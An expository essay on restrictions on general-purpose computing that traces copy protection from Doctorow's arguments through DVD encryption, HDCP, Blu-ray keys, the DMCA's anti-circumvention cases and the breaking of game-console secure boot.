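# Enforcing restrictions on general-purpose computing, and the comparison with copy protection

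## What it means to restrict a general-purpose computer

A general-purpose computer can run any program it has the memory and time for, unlike a machine built for a single task. Laptops, phones, games consoles and data-centre servers are all general-purpose computers, and most new cars contain several. Restrictions on general-purpose computing are the laws, contracts and technical measures that someone other than the owner uses to try to stop such a machine from running certain programs or copying certain files. By the late 1970s, software companies were using them to try to stop customers from copying floppy disks. Film studios, record companies and governments later made their own demands, and some people now want similar limits on the chips and files behind powerful AI. Much of the experience so far comes from copy protection, which the industry calls digital rights management (DRM). It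 consists of technical measures that stop the holder of a file or device from copying or using content in ways the content's owner has not allowed.

A computer's processor can do a small number of things, such as copying a number from one place in memory to another, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to a different instruction depending on the result. A program is a list of these steps, stored in memory as numbers like any other data. The computer is general-purpose because loading a different program makes the same machine do a different job. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine of this sort can imitate every other, given enough memory and time.

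Suppose a legislature wants a computer that runs everything except program X. Removing the parts that X needs won't work, because X uses the same additions and jumps as a spreadsheet. The only option left is to add a supervisor, a program or circuit that inspects other programs and blocks the forbidden ones. If it uses a list of banned programs, a slightly changed copy of X won't be on the list. If it uses a list of approved programs, whoever keeps the list decides every program the owner may run. The supervisor also can't reliably judge programs by what they will do, because no procedure can predict this for every program, a result that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper.

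The definition's condition about memory and time leaves room for one kind of restriction. A machine that is too small or too slow for a program cannot in practice run it, and limiting size or speed requires no judgement about programs. Such limits matter little for songs, which any phone can play, but a good deal for programs that need thousands of specialised chips at once.

### Doctorow's argument

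The best-known case against supervisors comes from Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Berlin, Doctorow (2011) asked why reasonably competent legislators keep passing ineffective rules about computers. He answers that they rely on a rule of thumb that works well elsewhere, which is that a regulator can usually remove features from complicated things but not from simple, general ones. Nobody asks for a wheel that is useless to bank robbers, because everyone can see that no such wheel exists. A ban on hands-free phones in cars is reasonable to ask for, because a car without the phone is still a car. A computer is complicated like a car but general like a wheel, so legislators mistake a request for a computer that can't run some program for a modest one.

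From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes.
2. The nearest substitute is a full computer with a supervisor on it, which applies someone else's policy against the owner's wishes.
3. The supervisor has to be hidden from the owner, who would otherwise switch it off.
4. The supervisor fails anyway, and lawmakers respond to each failed rule with a stronger one.
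5. Copyright holders were only the first to ask. Richer and more influential industries will make the same request about radios, cars, 3D printers and gene sequencers.

The technical claims about what engineers can build have held up. Doctorow repeated them in 2025 in *The internet was made for privacy*, published in his newsletter Pluralistic. He argues that there is no such thing as "Turing-complete minus one" (a Turing-complete machine can run any program), and that all a government can do is make it a crime for people to modify their own computers. A blender contains a motor that only blends, but a games console sold as an appliance still contains a whole computer, plus software that stops the owner from using most of it.

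A famous example of hidden restrictions is the copy protection on Sony BMG's music CDs. In October 2005 Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, ran a routine security scan on his own machine and found what looked like a rootkit, which is malicious software that conceals an intrusion. Felten and Halderman recount in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* that he traced it to a Sony BMG CD, which had installed copy-protection software and then concealed it. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Halderman and Felten found that the two systems on the company's discs exposed users to serious security and privacy risks and had flaws that weakened the copy protection. Class-action lawsuits and a recall of millions of discs followed.

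But the logic requires only a supervisor that the owner cannot remove, and such a supervisor need not be hidden. Doctorow's own list of methods includes code-signing, in which the machine runs only software that carries an approved party's digital signature, and a manufacturer can do this openly. So the step from "supervisor" to "spyware" describes what Sony BMG did and what others may be tempted to do, but it does not follow from the nature of computers.

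In *The Coming Civil War Over General Purpose Computers*, Doctorow (2012) asks whether a computer's owner should always have the final say over it. People now travel inside computers, such as cars and aircraft, and have computers implanted in their bodies, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants. These machines have to be trustworthy, and somebody has to decide when a program may override a person. The case for supervisors is strongest here, because a car can kill people other than its owner.

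Doctorow's remaining predictions are about politics. He compares the growth of regulation to the nursery rhyme about the woman who swallows a spider to catch a fly, then a bird to catch the spider. His main example was the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill then before the US Congress, which by his account would have outlawed tools merely because they could defeat its website blocking. Congress shelved the bill a few weeks after the talk, following widespread protests, so the escalation is at least not automatic. Doctorow says copyright bills get as far as they do because hardly anyone thinks copyright is important enough to fight over. If so, a proposal that affected cars or medicine would attract more powerful lobbies, but also more opponents who were paying attention.

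The prediction that other industries would follow already had some support. A radio's properties used to be fixed at the factory, but a software-defined radio can change from a baby monitor to an air traffic transmitter when someone loads a different program. Doctorow reports that when the US telecoms regulator first considered such radios, it asked for comments on whether to require locked-down computers in all of them. He grants that some future programs will alarm even him, but concludes that bans on programs will be "wholly ineffective". Whether that is true depends on what a ban is supposed to achieve.

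### A lock and its key in the same hands

In copy protection, unlike ordinary secrecy, the intended recipient is also the attacker. In the textbook account of encryption, Alice sends Bob a scrambled message, and Carol, who intercepts it, cannot read it without the key. Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, pointed out that copy protection has no Carol. Alice sells Bob a film and a player, and Bob will not buy the film unless he can watch it. Alice therefore has to give him the scrambled film, the method of unscrambling it and the key, which is hidden somewhere inside the player.

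Software companies faced this problem long before films went digital. *There Were Always Enshittifiers* (Doctorow, 2025) describes papers from a 1979 Apple project to make a floppy disk that nobody could copy. Engineers spent days on each scheme, then handed it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who usually defeated it within minutes or hours. Wozniak was no ordinary customer, but he was attacking something every customer would have at home, and a computer must copy a program into memory to run it.

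Doctorow told Microsoft in 2004 that such locks are usually broken within minutes or days and only rarely survive for months. Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft had earlier put the typical figure at "months to years" in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (printed in 2003 as *The Darknet and the Future of Content Protection*). They added that the material behind those locks had been of little interest and was available elsewhere without a lock. The longer figure is therefore weak evidence of how long a lock would last on something that many people wanted.

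Even a good lock on the player leaves most of the seller's problems unsolved. Doctorow lists them in the 2011 talk. The seller must make the customer use the approved player, then stop her from saving the unscrambled file or finding the key. The seller must also stop her from sharing the file, telling others how she got it, or revealing the key. A lock on her machine cannot control what she tells other people, so legislators took on that part. From 1996 onwards they passed anti-circumvention laws, which forbid breaking a technical lock, or supplying tools that break it, whether or not any copying follows.

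### The class break

A class break is a single discovery that defeats every device or file of the same kind, because others can copy the method almost for free. In *Class Breaks*, the security expert Schneier (2016) gives the example of hotel locks. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a flaw in the design of an electronic lock may make a card that opens every door, then publish the software so that people with no skill can do the same. Schneier compares the change to the difference between house fires, which hit one home at a time, and floods, which hit the whole town or nobody, though attackers, unlike floods, look for weak points.

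Biddle and colleagues similarly sorted copy-protection systems by whether breaking one copy of the player helps break others, and found that in most commercial systems it does. But even if every player had its own key and defences, so that cracking one didn't help with the next, the person who cracked one could still post the unscrambled film or song. Edward Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, called this "break once, infringe anywhere", and concluded that once file sharing is widespread, copy prevention has to be perfect to work at all.

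A leaked file and a copied unlocking method are therefore different failures, though people often confuse them. A leaked file makes one film available to everybody, while a copied method unlocks every film and every machine. If the restriction is on what a device may run, as with AI chips that run only with a licence, unlocking one device doesn't help the owner of another unless the same method works on both. Locks that differ from one device to the next could therefore be useful for such restrictions, even though they could not protect a film.

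### Where to apply a restriction, and what counts as enforcing it

A government or company can restrict what users do, the supply of tools, the device itself, or a chokepoint, which is a firm, factory or service that many people depend on and a regulator can reach. The fight over music sharing around 2000 involved all four.

Taking action against users requires identifying them. Biddle and colleagues noted that people who shared files on Gnutella, a network with no central server, were not anonymous, and that a tiny fraction of them supplied most of the files, so a few well-chosen lawsuits could seriously damage the network. The engineers saw little that anyone could do about friends who swap files privately.

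Rules on software tools can be enforced against companies that sell software under their own names. They are much less effective against hobbyists, who were already sharing disk-cracking programs in the days of floppy disks.

One proposal for restricting devices was to hide an inaudible mark in each song and have every computer check for it. Biddle and colleagues thought this hopeless, because users can replace a software check, and attackers defeat a hardware check within days of its release, while buyers expect to keep the hardware for years. A device with the check is also strictly less useful than one without it, so no one would choose it unless the law left them no alternative.

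Copyright holders won most clearly where file sharing depended on a central point they could attack. Early music sites ran on the servers of universities and internet providers, and threatening letters were enough to close them. Napster, the service that made file sharing popular in 1999, left the songs on its users' machines but kept a central index. A court ordered it to block certain searches and then to police the whole index, and users left as the selection shrank. Gnutella came next and had no index to seize. The engineers who argued that file sharing would survive every attempt to stop it still called legal action the most powerful challenge it faced.

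Whether any of this counts as enforcement depends on what the word means. It can mean preventing the forbidden act altogether. Felten applied this standard, and copy protection on mass-market goods did not meet it. Enforcement can also mean delaying the act, which is worth money to anyone whose product earns most of its revenue early. Or it can mean making the act require more effort or skill, or carry more legal risk, so that some people give up, as many of Napster's users seem to have done. Class breaks particularly weaken this last kind of enforcement, because once someone publishes the software, nobody else needs the skill.

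A rule can also change what firms sell while having almost no effect on what individuals do. Doctorow complained in 2004 that a decade of DVD had brought smaller and cheaper players but nothing like the new markets that the video recorder had opened. One company was asking $30,000 for a jukebox that held thirty films, built by his estimate from $600 worth of parts. He blamed the licence terms that came with the DVD lock. His criticism of copy protection is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that copy protection is "wholly ineffective", because a restriction that pirates ignore can still limit what an entire industry sells.

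### The case for laws that some people break

Defenders of copy protection argued that it fails only if it must stop everyone, a standard nobody applies to anything else. Almost every law is broken by some people, and legislatures keep theft laws even though shoplifting continues. The defenders compared copy protection to a speed bump because it only has to stop ordinary customers, not experts.

Doctorow replies that ordinary customers do not have to break the lock, because they can search for a copy that an expert has already unlocked. He adds that the lock hinders the wrong people. His example is a mother who bought *Toy Story* on DVD and tried to tape it so that her children would ruin the tape and not the disc. A protection signal spoiled the recording, but a pirate would have got round it with a ten-dollar gadget. The reply is strong, but it assumes that unlocked copies are easy to find,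 and the closure of Napster suggests that the law can sometimes make them harder to find.

Doctorow himself has made one of the better statements of the opposing view. Writing about privacy law in Pluralistic in 2025, he concedes that some companies would have spied on their customers even if Congress had banned it decades ago, but he thinks the ban would still have been well worth having. Fraudulent online shops exist, but they do not list on stock exchanges, and they operate covertly until someone shuts them down. Illegal surveillance businesses would likewise have been short of capital and constantly trying to avoid being shut down.

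That is mostly consistent with what he says about copying. A privacy law restrains companies, which have investors and addresses, while a ban on copying has to restrain millions of people at home. Each company that stops spying leaves its own customers better off, whatever its rivals do, but if ninety-nine people in a hundred decline to unlock a film, the hundredth can still supply all the others. An imperfectly enforced law is therefore worthwhile where harm grows with the number of offenders, but not where a single offence causes most of the harm.

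Restrictions also harm lawful users. Techdirt's *The Ongoing War On Computing; Legacy Players Trying To Control The Uncontrollable*, a response to the 2011 talk, predicted that restrictions would never eliminate the general-purpose computer but would do considerable collateral damage. Defenders of any rule have to show that it delays circumvention, raises its cost or restrains commercial actors enough to justify that damage.

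Restrictions may be easier to enforce when the restricted thing is not widely distributed. Biddle and colleagues were pessimistic only about protecting objects that a seller distributes to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They expressly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold and whose holders don't need to give a stranger the key.

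## DVD copy protection and the law against breaking it

By the summer of 2000 more than five million American households owned a DVD player, and every player contained keys that the film studios needed to keep secret from its owner. The studios had been slow to sell films in digital form because every digital copy, even a copy of a copy, is as good as the original. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), an encryption scheme proposed by the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba. They began selling discs early the next year, and CSS was broken about two and a half years later.

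### How the Content Scramble System worked

CSS is a chain of keys in which each key unlocks the next. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, worked out the steps from leaked code:

1. The manufacturer builds a small set of player keys into each player.
2. Every disc has one disc key, stored in 409 scrambled copies, and each copy opens with a different player key. The player tries its own keys until one works.
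3. The player checks the result against another scrambled value on the disc, which comes out right only if the disc key is correct.
4. The disc key unlocks a title key for the film. The player combines the title key with a few bytes from each block of the film and unscrambles that block.

Manufacturers got their player keys by signing a licence. The judge in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (Southern District of New York, 2000), the main American case on DVD copying, found that the licence charged no royalties, only a fee of about $9,200 per product category. In return, the manufacturer promised to guard the keys and not to build any product with a digital output that people could use for copying. Hundreds of companies signed, and carelessness by any one of them could expose the secret.

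Each key was 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. The designers chose that length because US export rules then restricted anything stronger. *The Norwegian DVD case* (Borgarting Appellate Court, 2003) gives 64 bits as the minimum for reasonable security, which allows about 17 million times as many keys.

A single exposed player key could unlock every disc on sale, because every disc carried a copy of its disc key that the player key could decrypt. The licensing body could have left that copy off future discs. But CSS gave the same keys to every player of a given model, so new films would also have stopped playing for honest owners of that model. The exposed key would still have unlocked discs already sold.

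### How DeCSS spread

The careless licensee was Xing, which made a DVD player program for Windows. According to the Borgarting Appellate Court, somebody calling himself "the nomad" reverse-engineered the program in September 1999 and found its keys more or less unprotected. An online contact called "mdx" then offered the unscrambling code to Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager. Johansen combined it with another programmer's code for communicating with the disc drive and added an interface that anyone could use. After testing the resulting program on a small part of *The Matrix*, he posted it online as DeCSS on 6 October 1999. The American court called him its principal author, but the Norwegian judges, who had the group's chat logs, concluded that he had played a smaller part.

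Johansen wanted to keep the source code private because he feared that the licensing body would withdraw Xing's keys if it learned which ones he was using, and DeCSS would then stop working. He published the code by accident on the first day and took it down within hours, but someone reposted it anonymously on 25 October.

By then, withdrawing the Xing keys would have achieved little. On 26 October a message to a mailing list for Linux video developers, *CSS key generation analysis* (1999), pointed out that anyone with one valid player key could find others by a 40-bit search. Two weeks later Stevenson showed that no player key was necessary. The check value in step 3 lets an outsider test guesses at the disc key, and flaws in the cipher cut the work from a trillion steps to about 34 million. The search took less than 18 seconds on his 450 MHz home computer. Xing's mistake had started the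 break, but once outsiders had studied the cipher, they could have broken CSS without it.

The studios noticed DeCSS in October 1999 and sent letters to the websites that offered it. Some complied, but hundreds of others did not. Biddle and his Microsoft colleagues later noted that people were wearing the code on T-shirts.

It is less clear how much harm this did, and the two courts disagreed about it. The Norwegian judges thought that copying films over the internet was barely practical in 1999, because an uncompressed film would take about 12 days to send over an ISDN line, then a fast home connection. The American judge heard from an expert who unlocked *Sleepless in Seattle* in under 45 minutes, compressed it to fit on a one-dollar CD, and then spent about six hours trading it with a stranger for a copy of *The Matrix*. The studios admitted that they had no direct evidence of any particular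 person using DeCSS to put a film online. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about compression and users' connection speeds, and the American judge's forecast of growing traffic proved more accurate over the next few years.

### Section 1201 in court

Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in October 1998, a year before DeCSS appeared. Section 1201 of the act, the American anti-circumvention law, bans breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making, importing or offering a tool if the tool is primarily designed to break such a lock, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its seller for that purpose.

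Congress also required the Librarian of Congress to exempt, every three years, people whose lawful uses suffer under the first ban, as the Second Circuit explained in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). These exemptions do not extend to the bans on tools, so a teacher may be allowed to unlock a disc even though no company is allowed to sell her the software to do it.

In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine called *2600* and had put DeCSS on its website. His lawyers argued that a 40-bit cipher was too weak to count as a lock that "effectively controls access". Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this because Congress had defined the phrase by what a measure does in ordinary operation, and because a law limited to unbreakable locks would protect only locks that didn't need it. This is probably the most consequential point in the case, since it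 means that a company can get full legal protection for a very weak lock.

Corley also argued that a court order was futile because DeCSS was already everywhere. After a preliminary order he had removed his own copy but kept a list of links to others, which had grown to nearly five hundred by July 2000. Kaplan admitted that the argument troubled him. He replied that accepting it would reward defendants who encouraged others to break the law, and that a man who sets fire to a pasture cannot excuse himself by pointing to an approaching wildfire. Kaplan banned the posting and the links, but for links he required clear proof that whoever made one knew what it led to and meant to spread it. The appeal court upheld the order in 2001 and rejected the argument, which lawyers had developed in the earlier encryption cases, that the ban violated free speech.

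Johansen was tried twice in Norway and acquitted both times. He was charged under a law against unauthorised access to data, and the judges did not accept that he lacked authority to watch films he had bought. Norwegian copyright law allowed private copies, which were useful because discs scratch easily, and a prohibition in tiny print on the cover could not remove that right. Rieber-Mohn (2004), in *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case*, adds that the prosecution had not proved that anyone else used DeCSS on unlawfully acquired films, and that a possible unlawful use was not enough when the program also had a lawful one. The prosecutors gave up the case in January 2004, according to EDRi's *Norway*. Norway adopted its own anti-circumvention law the following year.

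The studios won in New York and lost in Oslo, but neither case got rid of the program. They did much better against companies. 321 Studios, an American firm, sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops until a federal court in California ordered it to stop in February 2004, and the firm closed that summer. In 2008 RealNetworks launched RealDVD, which copied a disc to the buyer's computer but kept the copy encrypted and tied to that machine. A judge blocked it in 2009, accepting that customers might well be entitled to back up their own discs but ruling that selling them the tool was still illegal. RealNetworks settled the next year and abandoned the product.

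The law had removed from the market the product that went furthest to accommodate the studios, while anyone could still download free software that unlocked the same discs and put no restriction on the copies. For years, the law also prevented large American companies from selling a product that let people copy films from DVDs the way they copied CDs to a music player.

### Forty keys and a master secret

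CSS failed partly because many players shared the same keys. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen, gives each device its own keys. HDCP failed for a different reason, which is relevant to any system that issues individual keys from a common secret.

In HDCP, every device has a public pattern of 40 ones and zeros, and 40 private numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange patterns. Each device then adds up its own private numbers at the positions where the other's pattern has a one. Both get the same total, which they use as a shared key.

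A version with two numbers instead of forty shows how this works. Suppose the licensing authority keeps a secret grid with 3 and 5 in the first row and 5 and 2 in the second. A player with the pattern (1, 0) receives the first row as its private numbers, and a television with the pattern (0, 1) receives the second. The player picks out its second number, 5, and the television picks out its first, which is also 5. They agree on 5 without sending it along the cable. But anyone who opens both devices has the whole grid and can invent a third device with the pattern (1, 1). Its private numbers are 3 + 5 = 8 and 5 + 2 = 7, and the existing devices will accept it.

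The real grid has 40 rows and 40 columns, so it contains 1,600 numbers. Each device someone opens yields 40 equations, so 40 devices yield 1,600, which is enough provided that no device's pattern is a combination of the others. In 2001 Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues calculated in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that 40 randomly chosen devices are enough about 30% of the time, 44 are enough 94% of the time, and 50 are almost always enough. Devices transmit their patterns freely, so an attacker can check that a set of devices will be enough before opening any of them. An ordinary computer can then solve the equations in seconds.

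An attacker might not even need to take devices apart to get the keys. The licence offered manufacturers 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, or $1.60 a set, so forty sets came to $64. Crosby and colleagues wrote that the authority was in effect selling a large part of its master secret to every customer. HDCP included a blacklist for leaked keys, but anyone with the master secret can make new keys that are not on the list. The designers had wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates and invented their own mathematics to fit. The researchers estimated that a design built from standard parts would have needed up to three times as many gates.

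About five years later, according to CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, Hollywood was still planning to rely on HDCP despite its published weaknesses. One plausible reason is legal. A manufacturer that wants its television to accept a protected signal needs keys, which it can get only by signing a licence with rules about outputs and copying. After Kaplan's ruling, a manufacturer that skipped the licence and broke the protection could expect a lawsuit, however weak the protection was.

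In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the HDCP master key online. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed the key was genuine. The leak had less effect than DeCSS. Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* relayed an assessment that CSS could be broken in software, whereas using the HDCP key would take custom hardware. The studios therefore had to worry more about black-market manufacturers than about a free downloadable program. Film pirates also had easier sources, including the disc itself.

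### Keys that can be revoked

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) was designed with the failure of CSS in mind. It reached the market in 2006 on Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD. AACS uses 128-bit encryption and can give every individual player its own keys. Each disc carries a block of data from which a player calculates the key to the film, unless the licensing body has excluded that player. When a player's key leaks, the body changes the block on future discs so that the compromised player can't open them but other players still can.

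HD DVD's copy protection was first broken within the year, in December 2006, when a programmer published a tool that unlocked the discs with keys from the memory of a player program on an ordinary PC. By February 2007 someone had found a key that worked on nearly all the discs then on sale. The licensing body revoked the keys of the affected software that spring, and people using that software had to install an update to watch new films. SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had a way around the new block before the first discs with it officially went on sale. When the news site Digg deleted posts containing the February key, its users reposted the number so many times that the site stopped deleting it.

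Revocation still made copying harder to sustain. DeCSS had to succeed only once, but a Blu-ray copying program needs someone to keep finding keys for as long as studios keep changing the media key block. SlySoft built a business on selling these updates, and it kept its keys secret so that the licensing body could not easily tell which ones to revoke. As a business, it could also be sued, and it closed in 2016 under legal pressure. Within weeks, its developers had resumed work under another name.

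Revoking a leaked key has limited value for films, because a film that someone has already unlocked stays unlocked. Revocation would be more useful to someone who needs to control what a machine does in the future, but it would still depend on finding out which key has leaked and on the machines receiving the new instructions.

### What researchers and competitors paid

The bans on tools also affected people who had no interest in films. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson found weaknesses in HDCP in 2001 and refused to publish them because of the DMCA. Scott Crosby did publish, but wrote in a personal statement that he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes unless the law changed. Section 1201 contains an exception for good-faith encryption research, which Kaplan had cited as a reason not to worry, but it evidently did not reassure some of the researchers it was meant for.

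They had reason to be cautious. In April 2001 the record industry sent Edward Felten a letter warning of legal action if he presented his results on a scheme for marking music files. He withdrew the talk, went to court, and presented the results in August after the industry said it would not sue. In July the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had just spoken at a conference in Las Vegas, over a program his employer sold for removing restrictions from e-books. Prosecutors later dropped the case against him, and a jury acquitted the company in December 2002. Although no court found any of these people guilty or liable, the threat of legal action harmed those who would have told the public how weak the protections were.

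Lexmark tried to use section 1201 to block competing toner cartridges. Its printers checked for a chip in the cartridge, and Static Control sold chips that let other firms' cartridges pass the check. A judge ordered Static Control to stop selling them in early 2003. An appeal court reversed him in October 2004, partly because anyone who had bought the printer could already read the program that Lexmark claimed to be protecting. Later courts have been wary of such claims, but the order had kept Static Control from selling the chips for more than a year and a half.

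DVD buyers objected to the regional zones that players enforced. The Norwegian judges found that films cost about half as much in the United States as in Europe, so the zones stopped Europeans from shopping around. Some Norwegian shops sold discs that would not play on Norwegian equipment. Linux developers had a different problem, because they could not keep a licensed key secret in code that anyone may read. Kaplan answered that two companies had obtained licences for Linux players, but this did little to help developers who wanted to write an open-source one.

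The exemptions have since reduced some of these problems. Those in force in 2026 run from October 2024 to October 2027 and cover, among other things, security research and the repair of vehicles, phones and commercial kitchen equipment. The Librarian declined a request to cover people who test AI models for bias and other harms, after the Copyright Office advised that section 1201 was not the main obstacle to their work. In August 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a general free-speech challenge to the statute. The bans on tools remain, so an owner with an exemption may still have to write her own software to break the lock.

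### The darknet argument, tested

Biddle and his colleagues made a general case against copy protection in 2002. They used "darknet" to mean any network through which people share copies, whether online or on discs passed between friends. They assumed three things: some users will always obtain a popular work in a form they can copy, people will copy what interests them if they can, and fast connections link these people. A seller therefore competes with free copies on the darknet. They concluded that stronger locks could reduce sales, because a locked song is worth less to a customer than the unlocked one she can get for nothing, and that sellers should compete on convenience and price.

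The first premise has held up very well. CSS and AACS both leaked, and in time so did nearly everything else on sale. But the conclusion also depends on what Felten called "break once, infringe anywhere" on his blog Freedom to Tinker (2002), and the Microsoft engineers were more careful about that step. They wrote that even an easily broken lock is highly effective if sharing stays within isolated groups of friends, and that the lock's effectiveness depends on how quickly and conveniently copies travel between groups.

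Rights holders can still reply that a lock need only stop casual copying, and the DVD is their best example. American disc sales kept rising for several years after DeCSS, and Biddle and colleagues themselves said that the format had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations. But they also offered another explanation, that only very determined people bothered to download films because the files were huge and a rental cost a few dollars. We cannot tell from sales figures alone whether the lock or the inconvenience of downloading limited copying.

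Music is a better test, because the record companies removed copy protection from a product that otherwise stayed the same. EMI dropped it from its downloads in 2007, and the other large companies had followed by 2009. Laurina Zhang (2018), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, compared albums before and after the change and found that digital sales rose by about 10%. The gain was around 30% for less popular albums, with no clear effect on hits. If copy protection had been preventing a lot of casual copying, sales should have fallen. However, nearly all the same songs were already on CDs without copy protection, so removing it from downloads made very few additional songs easy to copy.

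NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) found that piracy of those programmes then rose by about 11% relative to other networks' programmes. It seems that some viewers had been willing to pay for copy-protected episodes on iTunes, and turned to piracy when they lost that convenient way to buy them.

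Streaming then largely replaced the music download. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, estimated that Spotify reduced piracy but also cut paid downloads by one for every 137 streams, and that the two effects on the industry's income roughly cancelled out. So Biddle and his colleagues were right that convenience would do more against piracy than copy protection had. They were less right about selling unprotected files, since Spotify and Netflix both use copy protection. Few subscribers notice it, and it mainly stops downloads from working after a subscriber stops paying.

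Film and television have not matched music's success in reducing piracy. MUSO, which tracks piracy and sells anti-piracy services, counted about 216 billion visits to piracy websites in 2024, less than a tenth of them for music. A good part of the difference is probably because one music subscription includes nearly every song, while a viewer who wants everything needs several video subscriptions. However, visits are a crude measure, and some people who pirate television would not have paid for it at any price.

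## Locked consoles, phones and PC games

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, kept out unapproved software for about six months. The Xbox One went on sale in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its start-up protection until March 2026. Owners were free to take either console apart at home, so a lock on a device in the customer's hands can last much longer than the DVD's did.

Console makers have a strong reason to pay for good locks. They often sell the machine below cost and recover the money from royalties on games, so they lose money on an owner who plays only pirated games. Players who modify their consoles can also cheat online, which drives away other customers.

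A console can keep out unapproved programs just by checking digital signatures, whereas a DVD player had to contain the secret that unlocked the film. A signature is a number that the manufacturer calculates from a program with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The private key never has to leave the manufacturer, so an owner who takes the console apart should find nothing that would let her sign her own programs.

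### How secure boot works

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the next stage's digital signature and refuses to run unapproved software. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, describe how the Xbox 360 did it. In outline:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program from its boot ROM, a memory that the factory fixes in the chip itself. Nobody can change it afterwards, including Microsoft.
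2. That program copies the second stage from a storage chip on the circuit board, decrypts it and checks Microsoft's signature.
3. The second stage reads a set of tiny fuses that record which updates the console has had. If the software is older than the fuses indicate, the console stops, so an owner can't go back to a version with a known flaw.
4. Later stages decrypt, check and start the hypervisor, a small supervisor that runs beneath the operating system.
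5. The hypervisor checks the signature on each game before it lets the code run, and blocks later changes to that code.

Every check relies on the ones before it. Microsoft can fix a mistake in the hypervisor with an update, but a mistake in the boot ROM stays in every console already sold.

### What broke the consoles

| Console | Released | Publicly broken | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 | An exposed key and a faulty start-up check |
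| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006 (copied games), 2007 (unapproved programs) | Disc-drive software, then a hypervisor bug |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 | The hypervisor, then Sony's signing keys |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026, original model only | Resistance of the boot ROM to voltage faults |

Microsoft put the first Xbox's boot code on a chip separate from the processor, because a custom processor with room for the code would have cost more. Whenever the console started, the code and a decryption key crossed the circuit board unencrypted. Microsoft assumed that amateurs could not record data from such fast connections, but Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, did so within months.

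The boot code was also supposed to detect changes to the second stage, but it checked only the last 32 bits. That would have been enough with the cipher Microsoft first chose, because any change would have garbled everything after it. Late in the design, Microsoft switched to a cipher without this property and didn't notice that this made the check ineffective. People could then change anything in the second stage except the last 32 bits without being detected. Sellers soon offered "modchips", small add-on chips that supplied altered start-up code, and some needed no soldering.

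In the Xbox 360, Microsoft moved the boot code into the processor, and attackers turned to the disc drive. The processor could check a game's signature but relied on the drive to tell whether the disc was an original. Early drives ran any software loaded onto them, and people soon altered them to accept copied discs. Microsoft and its suppliers repeatedly revised the drive. One version had a wire inside the chip that prevented the drive's software from being rewritten, and hobbyists bought kits that helped them drill through the casing and cut the wire.

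Running unapproved programs took longer. The hypervisor checked only half of a 64-bit number and then used all of it, which let attackers take control. Microsoft fixed the bug in early 2007, and the fuses should have stopped owners from returning to the faulty version. But one of the checks compared a secret code byte by byte and stopped at the first wrong byte. By timing the rejection, an attacker could work out each byte in at most 256 guesses and finish within a day. In 2011 hackers found that a reset pulse too short to restart the processor could corrupt a comparison, so that altered software passed. Harrison and colleagues report that the final version of the circuit board ended these attacks too, although in 2025 a programmer published a software attack on the console's last operating system.

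Even after its consoles' copy protection was broken, Microsoft could punish owners who modified them, because it ran the online service. In November 2009 it banned modified consoles from Xbox Live, by some estimates as many as a million. Their owners could still play copied games offline, but not online.

Sony took a more open approach at first, letting PlayStation 3 owners install Linux with restricted access to the graphics chip. In January 2010 George Hotz, an American hacker already known for unlocking the iPhone, announced that he had used electrical pulses to take control of the hypervisor while running Linux. Sony responded on 1 April with an update that removed the Linux option. Owners who refused the update lost online play and, before long, the ability to play new games. Sony had advertised the feature, and buyers who had never copied a game lost it. A US Air Force laboratory, which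 was building a supercomputer from about 1,700 of the consoles, could no longer count on finding replacements. Owners sued, and Sony agreed in 2018 to pay $3.75 million.

In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had given away its private signing keys by mistake. In the system Sony used, a signature *s* comes from the formula

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is a number calculated from the program, *d* is the private key, and *k* is a random number that must be new each time. The number *r* is public and depends on *k*. Sony used the same *k* every time. Suppose that *r* is 2, and that programs with *h* = 2 and *h* = 10 have the signatures 2 and 4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *k* = (10 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 4, and putting that back into the first gives *d* = (2 × 4 − 2) / 2 = 3. The real numbers are enormous and the arithmetic wraps round like a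 clock, but two signatures are still enough.

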